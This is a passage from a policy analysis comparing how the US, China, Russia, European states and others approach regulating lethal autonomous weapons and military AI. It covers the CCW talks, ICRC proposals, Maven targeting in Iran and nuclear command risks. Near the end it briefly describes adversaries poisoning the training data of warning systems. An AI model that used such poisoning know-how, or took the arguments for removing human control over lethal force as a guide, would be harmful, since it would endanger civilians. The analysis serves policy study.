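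A strict reading of the supervision requirement could rule out the drone in the valley, because nobody can supervise a weapon that is out of contact. The committee probably doesn't intend this, since the same draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Lawmakers may only want weapons to have the means of supervision when a communications link exists. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

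The Republican majority accepted this language into the draft, although most of it came from a Democratic bill. A shorter House version gives the Pentagon more freedom. The Arms Control Association said the Senate text's final passage was uncertain.

### AI-supported targeting in Iran

The reported American use of AI against Iran in 2026 mostly involves Maven, a decision-support system. An approval process designed for weapons is a poor fit for software that leaves the strike to a person. In his letter, Gallego also asked how the new directive would deal with recommendations from such software.

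The most serious allegation is that old information led Maven to target a school in Minab, which was then struck. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the article in The Guardian in which Baker made this argument. The building had stopped being part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound by 2016. On this account, the strike happened because people had failed to update a database and others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal", not because the software malfunctioned.

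If Baker is right, the case shows how a person can approve a strike without controlling it. An operator who saw a military compound on the screen could have followed every rule and still authorised an attack on a school. More time might have helped, but only if someone had used it to check the building against recent images.

The account does not establish, however, who checked the target, how long they had, or whether older methods would have caught the mistake. Armies have bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated records without using AI. To blame automation, an investigator would have to show that Maven recommended the school and that the system's pace kept staff from making a check they would otherwise have made.

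Small Wars Journal also cites a report in The New Yorker that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number is hard to interpret, because a careful officer could spend an hour between two clicks. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September said targeting may now move faster than people can verify what they are attacking. That would be a serious failure under the American standard as well as the stricter ones, since a person who can't verify a target is hardly exercising judgment about it.

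### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger French army. Hegseth compared the longbow to cheap drones that could destroy expensive conventional weapons.

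Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the timetable in a one-page memo of 30 November. The team was to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, the Pentagon was to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command was to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the project's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no legislation passed. The Senate committee's draft also calls for a robotics and autonomous systems command, so the idea has support outside the Pentagon.

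Despite its name, the command is weak evidence that the United States will let machines make decisions to kill. Its approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned aircraft may still have a pilot on the ground who chooses every target. But the command does create pressure towards more autonomy, because each remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, and a force that wants very large numbers of cheap drones will eventually run short of pilots.

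### China's five characteristics

China is the only one of the three that says it wants a legal ban. It has told other governments that existing law is not robust enough and questioned whether national weapons reviews are sufficient, which means it disagrees with the United States and Russia. It suggests modelling the ban on the CCW protocol that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely.

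In a 2018 paper for the expert group, China's foreign ministry listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it used them to define an "unacceptable" class of weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako, stresses that a weapon must meet all five criteria before China would prohibit it.

| Characteristic | What the 2018 paper means by it | Why few weapons would meet it |
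|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough payload to kill | Most armed systems meet this one |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A weapon falls outside if a person supervises it or can redirect it at any stage |
| Impossibility of termination | Once the weapon starts, there is no way to stop it | Commanders want to be able to call off an attack, and designers can add an abort command or a timer |
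| Indiscriminate effects | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A weapon that attacks only things matching a target profile is selective, even if it makes mistakes |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | An army can freeze the software before use, and has good reason to, because tests mean little if the weapon then changes |

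Even a traditional landmine would fall outside the definition. It is lethal, acts without human control, cannot be called back and explodes under anyone who steps on it, but it does not learn. The drone in the valley would also fall outside the definition. It may meet the autonomy criterion because its operators cannot reach it, but it looks for a particular kind of vehicle and stops when its time runs out.

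China's criteria also overlap with existing law, because a weapon that kills regardless of the target already violates the principle of distinction. The ban would therefore mostly cover weapons that no state could lawfully use, and those weapons would also have to be impossible to stop and able to teach themselves new abilities. An army probably wouldn't want such a weapon, since its commanders would have to worry about it turning on friendly troops.

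The termination criterion is also somewhat ambiguous. When an enemy jams the link to a drone that has an abort command, nobody can stop the drone, at least for a while. If that counts as an impossibility of termination, the criterion covers many more weapons. But the wording suggests a device with no means of being stopped at all, and this narrower reading fits the rest of the list.

Bode and colleagues credit a narrow definition with conceptual clarity. States may also accept a small prohibition more readily than a large one, and could extend it later. The ban on blinding lasers is similarly narrow, covering only lasers designed to blind people permanently. These arguments are less convincing for China's category, because armies are unlikely to build the weapons in it, whereas a laser that blinds soldiers was a practical weapon with an obvious use.

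### China's language on human control

China proposes a second tier for weapons outside the banned class, which would be regulated to ensure "appropriate" human involvement. Its delegates often say that weapons must always remain under human control, and in 2021 its foreign ministry supported an agreement against fully autonomous weapons that do not allow "human suspension at any time". Mako concludes that in practice this is closer to having a person on the loop than to requiring a person to approve every attack.

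This brings China fairly close to the United States, which also relies on the word "appropriate". Both positions would permit a drone that selects and attacks a vehicle while an operator watches and can stop it. They differ over whether to put any rules in a treaty. The United States has a detailed domestic procedure and resists international law on the subject. China favours international law in principle, but Bode and colleagues found no publicly accessible Chinese law or other measure that bans the development of autonomous weapons.

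China wants negotiations only once conditions are ripe, which according to the Lieber Institute article means after states reach consensus on definitions and scope. This condition gives China much control over the timing, since it can withhold that consensus. Now that the expert group has agreed on a definition, China will find it harder to argue that states don't agree on what they are discussing, though it can still say that the scope of a treaty is unsettled.

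Bode and colleagues had noticed the same hesitation in person at the expert group, where the Chinese delegation showed no clear urgency about a binding instrument. Mako found the five criteria unchanged in China's contributions through 2025, and found no new working papers or shifts in rhetoric by early 2026. China's position has thus been stable for about eight years, while the weapons have changed a great deal.

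### "Intelligentized" warfare

China's military planners expect AI to transform war. Their 2019 white paper, *China's National Defence in the New Era*, describes "intelligentised" warfare, in which algorithms and automation matter the way networks and precision weapons did before. The 2023 comparison finds that China, like the other two powers, is deeply invested in building AI and autonomy into its new generations of weapons. It bases this finding on a separate study of China by Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode, who also co-wrote the comparison with three other researchers.

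Bode and colleagues mention armed and reconnaissance drones, robots with machine guns that manufacturers display at trade fairs, and several loitering munitions. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it. Three Chinese models, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets.

This capability is only reported, and a munition that finds a target may still wait for an operator's command. A manufacturer also has a reason to exaggerate, especially at an arms fair. The same caution applies to newer hardware such as the Jiutian drone. The available evidence supports the claim that China is building systems that could attack with little human involvement, but it doesn't show that Chinese forces have orders to use them that way.

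All of these weapons would be legal under China's proposed ban if an operator could stop them, or if their software did not keep learning after launch. Mako sees the definition as a low-risk position that lets China support humanitarian principles without giving up any weapon it is developing. This is a reasonable inference about motive from the text, but the same definition could have come from cautious lawyers who wanted to ban only weapons that nobody could justify.

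### Russia's case for existing law

Russia has not published an equivalent of the five characteristics and does not want one. Its delegates have consistently told the expert group that international humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones, and is therefore "sufficient". They call new rules premature because states have lacked a common definition of autonomous weapons and, in Russia's view, the weapons are still a future technology.

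Part of this argument is uncontroversial, and the United States has made a similar one. But a general rule can apply without making clear what a commander must do. Existing law, for example, requires feasible precautions but doesn't specify whether those include a working radio link to a drone. States that want a treaty mostly want to settle questions like this.

Bode and colleagues found a contradiction in Russia's argument that the debate concerns future systems and should therefore exclude existing weapons with high levels of automation. Russian experts cite experience with existing systems when they describe the benefits of autonomy, such as better precision and freedom from human error. If that experience is relevant to the benefits, it should also be considered when assessing the risks.

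Russia says it is committed to human control but objects to a shared standard for it. In a 2021 statement, its delegation wrote that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of control. One government could then require a person to approve every shot, while another could count a general's order to launch a thousand drones as sufficient control. Russia also says that states should not divide weapons into "good" and "bad" or politicise the technology.

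Russia's argument is a serious one, because armies have different equipment and face different threats, and a detailed international rule could suit some of them badly. The American preference for judgment that varies with the context starts from the same observation. But the United States has published the procedure by which it decides, so others can criticise it, while Russia asks them to trust its discretion.

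On 14 July 2022, Russia fired Kalibr cruise missiles at the city of Vinnytsia and said that it had hit a meeting of Ukrainian officers. The attack struck a residential area and killed more than twenty civilians. Bode and colleagues cite the strike to argue that Russia's claims about precise weapons and strict compliance with the law are not credible. The strike is weak evidence about autonomy, since a cruise missile can hit the wrong place even when people choose every target. But it weakens the claim that existing law is sufficient, at least where a state does not follow it. The same objection applies to a new treaty, and the researchers doubt that Russia would comply with one even if it joined.

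### Russian automation in Ukraine

Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian leaders presented their country as a rising power in military AI. Russia planned to use AI in command and control and developed prototypes of increasingly autonomous weapons, including some for nuclear forces. It also claimed to have used loitering munitions in Syria.

In the first year of the war in Ukraine, Russian forces struggled to operate drones efficiently, and observers cited by Bode and colleagues described the use of AI and autonomous features as minimal. In September 2022, the Ministry of Defence nevertheless announced a department for AI development, whose head claimed that almost all "high-precision" weapon models already contained AI. Bode and colleagues doubted this, partly because of the war's effect on the Russian economy. The claim is also nearly meaningless without more detail,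 because "AI" could refer to anything from image processing in a missile's seeker to a weapon that selects its own targets.

That assessment of Russia is now out of date. Drones have become central to the war, and jamming gives both sides a strong reason to automate them. If jamming cuts the link between a pilot and a drone, software can still finish the attack. In the simplest version, the pilot selects a target and the software steers the final approach. Such a drone is highly automated but is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose its target.

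Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets with the help of AI. This report calls for caution because it comes from Russia's enemy. Investigators who take apart a crashed drone can show that it carried a camera and a powerful computer, but it is harder to prove that the drone selected a particular target without a person's help.

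### How the 2023 comparison has held up

Bode and colleagues expected rivalry between the three powers to make agreement harder, and so far they have mostly been right. They described the United States and Russia as treating the consensus rule as a veto, and Russia used it as one at the Geneva conference in November 2026. Their account of China is still almost entirely accurate.

Their account of Russia's diplomatic position is more out of date. They described Russia as increasingly isolated in the expert group, with India, Israel and the United States among the few states that shared its opposition to new measures. On the annual UN resolution, India has since moved towards the majority, while the United States has moved away from it and joined Russia. Russia therefore votes alongside a much more powerful state than it did in 2024.

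The American reversal is also hard to explain by rivalry. The researchers trace American policy to competition with China and Russia, which both parties in Washington take seriously. That explains why administrations of both parties have refused a ban, but not why the American vote changed when the rivals had not. The new administration's hostility to what it calls bureaucracy probably matters as well.

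The evidence is mixed for the theory that practice creates norms. The Senate draft would turn an existing Pentagon practice into law, and lawmakers of both parties accepted lethal autonomous weapons as a starting point. But the practice of the leading military powers has not persuaded most other governments. Support for binding rules remained wide in 2026, after automated weapons had been spreading for several years. Armies may be creating a norm for themselves that other states reject.

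The evidence is still weakest on what any weapon did on its own in battle. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya, and many news outlets called this the first use of an autonomous weapon in combat. The head of the Kargu-2's manufacturer replied that it cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. Bode and colleagues treat the question of whether the munitions acted on their own as unresolved.

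## Where do European states, India, Israel and the supporters of a treaty stand?

Most other governments want some new rules, but they disagree about which weapons to ban, whether the rules should be binding, and how soon to write them. Creutz sorts states into three groups. African, Latin American and Caribbean states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, lead a group that wants a treaty prohibiting all autonomous weapons. Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands lead a second group, which favours a two-tier approach that would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest, through either a treaty or a non-binding document. The United States, Israel and Russia want no new binding rules.

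The groups overlap. Brazil and Mexico, for example, have joined Austria in proposing talks based on a two-tier text, although many of their neighbours would prefer a complete ban.

### The two-tier approach

The most detailed official version is in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS updated that December. The draft covers any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

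The first tier prohibits using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, including any that are indiscriminate by nature. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon where its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, so the same weapon could be legal in open desert and illegal in a town.

The second tier covers everything else. People must keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, the draft says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission through machine learning. They should also make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" would allow a weapon that nobody can call back, provided it has something like a timer.

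A weapon that can't be used lawfully is already illegal to use, so the first tier adds little to existing law. Most of the new content is in the second tier, where the draft says "should". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects to similar wording in the part about testing and legal reviews, which describes these steps as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. Many states are already legally required to review new weapons, and the group worries that the phrase would give the whole part less weight.

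Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute over whether "identify" means recognising a target or working out what a target looks like in the first place. On the second reading, the rules would exclude most weapons, because their target profiles come from a person. The December draft addresses this by adding that the rules still cover a weapon if an operator set the parameters of the target.

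By September 2026, 76 states had said they would negotiate on the basis of this draft or a similar version, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the 128. Automated Decision Research also counts 130 states that have supported a binding instrument at some point, while Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 midway through the November conference. These totals measure different things, and some of the 76 have not said they want the result to be binding.

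Opponents of a treaty also speak disproportionately often in the talks. Russia spoke most often at the expert group's March 2026 session. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that contributed most to the session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight didn't and five hadn't declared a position.

### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC also favours two tiers, but it would prohibit more. It writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". It would prohibit unpredictable ones and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest by target, area, duration, situation and scale.

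In August 2026 the ICRC told governments that the experts' draft was good enough to start negotiations but lacked two important rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supplies wording for both. One would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile represents people. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing them. It also fears that criminals and armed groups would get hold of these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

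A government could reply that enemy soldiers are lawful targets and that some front lines have no civilians left. That addresses the concern about civilians but not about surrender. A soldier who has just decided to give up may look almost the same to a sensor as one who is about to shoot. Human drone pilots can also kill people who are surrendering, but a pilot who sees raised hands can still call off the attack.

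The ICRC's other addition would limit autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. For the same reason, autonomous weapons could not attack the truck that may be carrying rockets. This is a real military disadvantage, because armies move a lot of supplies in ordinary trucks, though a person could still choose to attack one.

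According to the ICRC, earlier drafts included a limit of this kind, which later disappeared. The December text has a looser version that mentions only "military objects". In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the British advocacy group Article 36 also regrets the lack of a ban on weapons aimed at people. The group considers that ban critical but thought states were unlikely to agree on it soon.

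### What the experts removed in September

The text that the expert group agreed in September 2026 is weaker than the December draft. The United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article for China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably, instructed states to consider ethics, and called for people to review AI-identified targets before a strike. That last requirement would have ruled out most autonomous weapons if it applied to every target.

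The editing took place on the final day, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone. The Americans and Russians reportedly brought about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

Strangely, several of the deleted safeguards resemble rules in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. The American diplomats may have objected to including them in an international text, even a non-binding one, or they may have wanted to avoid endorsing rules that Washington was about to rewrite.

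### Seven states and a one-year deadline

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sought a treaty most urgently. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for an expert group, open to all CCW parties, that would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting.

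The plan only required negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September, without naming any weapons to ban. This helped states with different red lines support the same proposal, but it postponed the hardest argument, over whether to prohibit weapons that target people.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). This would have added only five days of negotiation, so most of the extra year would have gone to consultations between sessions. Most states backed the later deadline in November.

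The argument for agreeing a treaty soon is that states accept rules more easily before their armies depend on a weapon, as they did with blinding lasers. This argument is weaker for autonomous weapons because they are already in use.

### France, Germany and Britain

France and Germany want negotiations. In September 2025, they and 40 other states declared the experts' draft ready to negotiate. In October 2026, they were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It is less clear that either wanted to finish within a year, since so few states supported that deadline in November. Creutz also describes their group as open to either a treaty or softer rules.

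France wants a mandate that "bans completely autonomous weapons systems and regulates systems with autonomous functions". It probably wants to ban only a narrow class of weapons, such as those that nobody can supervise or limit, because it also welcomed the experts' report, which allows many weapons that pick and attack their own targets. A ban on all such weapons would be wider than the one the ICRC wants.

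France is also investing heavily in military AI. It plans to spend €2 billion by 2030, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research project for UNIDIR. It set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and has agreements for the French company Mistral to supply its forces with models, partly to reduce its dependence on other countries. None of this conflicts with a two-tier treaty, which would not restrict most military AI.

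Britain stayed out of both joint statements and has argued that existing humanitarian law is a sufficient basis for regulating these weapons. But it does not object to human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists Britain with Germany and Austria among the supporters of the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", though Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful". British and German diplomats thus agree on much of what people should do, but disagree about whether a new agreement should require it. Austria complicates the British argument because it thinks existing law already implies human control but still wants a treaty.

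Countries closer to Russia have more reason to be cautious. A March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint describes European withdrawals from the landmine treaty over Russian threats as part of the difficult background to the talks.

### India and Israel

India's main stated concern is that any rules should balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". Explaining its vote for the 2025 resolution, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and insisted that the CCW, where it has a veto, was the right forum.

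The yes vote did not mean that India wanted a treaty. In a September 2026 statement quoted by The Express Tribune (2026), Lex International named India among the "key opponents of negotiations", along with the United States, Russia and Israel. Lex International wants a treaty, so India might describe itself differently. But India has military reasons for caution, since it has disputed borders with China and Pakistan and fought Pakistan with drones in May 2025.

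Israel resists a binding treaty more openly. Creutz places it among the states that consider existing law or a political declaration sufficient, and in November 2026 it opposed a timetable for a binding instrument. It also disagreed with Britain and Germany over "context-appropriate" control, so its objections go beyond a treaty's legal form.

States that develop autonomous weapons argue that they save soldiers' lives, require fewer personnel and keep working when an enemy jams communications. These advantages appeal to Israel, a small country that is often at war. Israel also invests heavily in the technology and exports it. Its Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives at the source without an operator's approval. A treaty could restrict a product that Israel already sells, whereas many of the treaty's supporters see the weapons as something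 that others might use against them.

### Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine

Pakistan and India face each other's drones, but Pakistan has argued for binding rules since the early years of the talks. Only Russia and Austria spoke more often in the March 2026 session. Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023) notes that Pakistan, like India, prefers to work through the CCW. A weaker military power may gain more from limiting its neighbour's weapons than it loses by limiting its own, which would explain why the two countries draw opposite conclusions from the same conflict.

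Türkiye makes and exports armed drones, including the Kargu-2 at the centre of the dispute over Libya. It abstained on the UN resolution in 2023 and 2025. But it endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, according to Grantland and colleagues, so it accepts some common standards if they are voluntary.

Ukraine is the hardest of these countries to place. It neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained on it, and it did not vote in 2025. It has good reason to want limits on Russian weapons. In July 2026 it reported that an AI-guided Russian drone had hit a propane tank at a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia. But jamming pushes its own forces to automate their drones, and a strict rule on human control could forbid the most autonomous ones.

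### One munition under different rules

An example shows how these positions differ in practice. Suppose an army launches a munition that searches a fixed area for 30 minutes. If it finds a vehicle that matches the profile of a military radar, it attacks without waiting for human approval. An operator watches and can recall the munition at any time. If it finds no match, it destroys itself when the time runs out.

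This is a supervised autonomous weapon, with the operator on the loop. Suppose the army changes the target profile to people carrying rifles, and then removes the recall function. The operator is now out of the loop, although the timer still works.

In the table, "permitted" means the standard adds no conditions to existing law, and "restricted" means it allows the weapon under extra conditions. Most entries are inferences from general statements, because governments rarely say how their rules would apply to a particular weapon.

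| Standard | Radar vehicles, with recall | People, with recall | People, without recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Prohibited (stated) | Prohibited (stated) | Prohibited (stated) |
| ICRC proposal | Restricted (stated) | Prohibited (stated) | Prohibited (stated) |
| Experts' draft, December 2025 | Restricted (inferred) | Restricted, possibly excluded (inferred) | Restricted, possibly excluded (inferred) |
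| France | Restricted (inferred) | Restricted (inferred) | Unclear; possibly prohibited (inferred) |
| China | Restricted (inferred) | Restricted (inferred) | Outside its ban, but may break its demand for human control (inferred) |
| United States, 2023 directive | Restricted by senior review (inferred) | Restricted by senior review (inferred) | Restricted by senior review (inferred) |
| Britain, India, Israel and Russia | Permitted (inferred) | Permitted (inferred) | Permitted (inferred) |

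Germany and the seven states wanted to negotiate from the experts' text, so the row for the December draft is the best available guide to their positions, though Austria at least would probably push for more than the draft contains. The row's entries on targeting people are uncertain because, under the draft, states are to restrict these weapons to "military objects". Taken literally, that excludes people, but the ICRC and Article 36 both read the experts' work as lacking a ban on targeting them.

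Changing the target from radars to people makes a clear difference only under the ICRC's proposal. China's ban does not cover even the last version, since the munition attacks selectively and doesn't teach itself new abilities. But China has also supported an agreement against weapons that, like this munition, people cannot suspend at any time. American officials would probably find the last version hardest to approve, and the supervision requirement in the Senate's draft law might prohibit it.

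An attack with a permitted weapon can still be illegal. Britain, for instance, would expect any commander using the munition against people to obey the rules protecting civilians and those who surrender, and those rules might make it unusable in most places.

The original radar-hunting munition would be a harder case without its recall function. The December draft would probably still allow it, because the timer satisfies the "and/or". But the ICRC originally recommended effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation" (ICRC 2022), which would be hard to achieve with a weapon that nobody can contact for half an hour. Jamming creates the same problem for munitions with a recall function. A treaty that required a working link would therefore forbid these weapons where Ukraine most needs them, while one that accepted a timer would let them continue an attack after a bus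 had pulled up beside the radar.

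## Which risks of military AI does each government fear most?

Governments disagree about automation partly because they expect different things to go wrong. Five dangers come up repeatedly in their statements:

- A rival might automate first and gain an advantage.
- A system might malfunction or make mistakes.
- Fast machines might turn a crisis into a war before leaders can stop it.
- Attacks might unlawfully harm civilians.
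- A foreign supplier or government might control the technology, or refuse to share it.

The annex to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) contains the letters from 31 states and the European Union that the Secretary-General summarized. The General Assembly had asked for views on uses other than autonomous weapons, so supporters of a treaty worry about those weapons more than their letters show. A government can also easily list a risk, so the points it dwells on or objects to are more informative than those it mentions once.

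The United States is not among the 31. Its priorities appear instead in speeches, including its *Explanation of vote* against the Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI. The "main emphasis" in the table is an interpretation of these texts.

| Government | Main emphasis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Falling behind because of outside limits | UN involvement "would stifle innovation" |
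| China | A rival becoming dominant | Major powers should not seek "absolute military superiority" |
| Russia | Restrictions that others write | There are "no convincing grounds" for new ones |
| Britain | Escalation and error | AI may require "responses at machine speed" |
| France | Error, and misuse by hostile groups | Some results are "opaque or difficult to explain" |
| Mexico | Unlawful harm and escalation | States should ban weapons that cannot cancel an unwarranted attack |
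| Pakistan | Nuclear escalation | Deterrence "relies heavily on human rationality" |
| India | Stigma and lost access | States should avoid "stigmatization of technology" |

### The United States and outside limits

American diplomats mostly described military AI as a source of safety at the First Committee in October 2025. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), they predicted that AI would "reduce unintentional harm during conflict" by giving commanders a clearer picture, and make the world more stable. The only danger they connected with military AI was international bodies trying to control it.

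The United States was blunter when it explained its vote against the resolution on military AI. It said the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and over American "warfighters", which would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty". The Arms Control Association reports that the resolution arranged three days of talks. These could not bind the United States, but it was objecting to where they might lead. That concern had some basis, since the UN's work on autonomous weapons also began with discussions and had by then moved on to drafting elements of a possible instrument.

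American officials also care about accidents. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 largely to prevent unintended attacks, and the diplomats called their country the "gold standard" for using AI. Officials seem to think the United States can solve the problem of accidents by itself, but that other countries could cause it to fall behind.

### How China and Russia describe the danger

Chinese diplomats object to another country getting too far ahead in military AI, but seldom say that they fear falling behind. In its letter, China asked states to ensure that AI does not become a tool for invading other countries and "pursuing hegemony". At the 2026 REAIM summit, the Chinese delegation urged everyone to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The delegation also said that China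 would keep "intelligentizing" its forces but would not join an arms race, though a rival may struggle to tell the difference between the two.

Geopolitechs also summarises an analysis by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, of why neither power endorsed the summit's document. Jin thinks the United States wanted to protect its lead and China wanted room to catch up. As a reporter for a Chinese newspaper, Jin is not a neutral judge of American motives, but the analysis is almost as critical of China's motives.

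Russia was unusually optimistic about machines in its letter. It argued that AI can reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, their mental state, or their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Pakistan, by contrast, feared that machines would diminish "compassion, moral reasoning and human judgment". Russia may have been thinking of soldiers whose beliefs lead them to commit crimes, but many supporters of a treaty see a soldier's conscience as a safeguard.

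Russia mentioned ordinary technical dangers and recommended realistic tests, protection against unauthorised access and a way for operators to end a mission in an emergency. It used its strongest language about the Western-led summits on responsible military AI, saying that attempts to settle these questions outside the specialised UN forums would have "extremely negative consequences".

*The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It* (2023), by Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto, compares how American and Russian officials talk about these dangers. Strategic stability roughly means that nuclear powers have no strong reason to strike first or enter an arms race. The paper argues that AI's effect on stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology and each other's intentions, as well as on what the technology can do.

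For example, a government could use software that tracks mobile missile launchers to confirm that its rival is keeping to an arms control agreement. The rival might assume that the same software is meant to find and destroy the launchers, and only then would it have a reason to put its forces on alert. The study covers only what officials said, and officials exaggerate threats to win larger budgets, so it can't show how much these beliefs changed what either country built.

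### European governments and the supporters of a treaty

European governments worry more openly about error and escalation. Britain warned that the rush for an advantage could lead countries to use AI in unacceptable ways, and that opaque systems could make it harder to judge what an enemy intends. Germany feared nuclear escalation and the use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. But it insisted that states "must not" hamper technological progress.

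The fear of falling behind is more common among states near Russia. Finland, whose population is much smaller than Russia's, observed that better technology can make up for smaller numbers. Lithuania opposed excessive restrictions, "especially if irresponsible States refuse to accept any such constraints". Its argument is close to the American one, though Lithuania supports shared principles for responsible use. Ukraine worried about a new arms race, but also about armies rushing immature AI into weapons that misidentify their targets and kill civilians.

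Supporters of a treaty tend to doubt the benefits as well as fear the risks. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, Mexico told the First Committee that states should avoid "a narrative of the benefits" of military AI because talk of efficiency encourages more efficient militarisation instead of preventing conflict. Egypt, one of the few governments to rank the risks explicitly, wanted talks to prioritise command and target selection over logistics and surveillance, and offensive uses over defensive ones. Austria's letter gave more space to cyberattacks, disinformation and the spread of weapons than to civilian deaths, but referred readers to its separate position in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

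Few governments treated foreign control as their main concern, but it took two forms, dependence and exclusion. Norway, a rich country, feared relying on commercial systems whose updates it does not control, and France wanted its forces to use "sovereign data". Egypt and Iran were more worried about exclusion. Egypt opposed "discriminatory export controls", and Iran warned that the digital divide could become an "AI divide". A ban on military AI exports might reassure governments that fear the spread of these weapons, but it would confirm the fears of those that expect to be refused them.

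### How software could mislead a launch decision

Nuclear command and control is the best test of these differences, because almost every government says it wants people to stay in charge. Before a leader orders a launch, satellites and radars collect signals, analysts decide whether the signals show an attack, and officers prepare options. Software could distort any of these steps even if it could not launch a missile.

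*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, points out that developers have little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command. A system that does well in simulations could therefore fail in a real crisis.

Real attacks are also so rare that even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, there is only about a 1% chance that the attack is real. The manufacturer could still truthfully say that the system is right on 99.99% of days, and an officer who had heard only that number might trust the alarm far too much.

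An enemy could also corrupt the data used to train the system, perhaps so that it ignores a particular threat. RSIS warns that this "poisoning" can be subtle enough to go unnoticed until a crisis. Secrecy makes the corrupted data harder to find, since few people are allowed to examine the system.

Haste makes all of this worse because officers have less time to question a recommendation that looks objective. But faster software can also give people more time. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so software that interpreted the radar data in one minute instead of five would give a leader four more minutes to think. That benefit disappears if planners demand a faster response instead.

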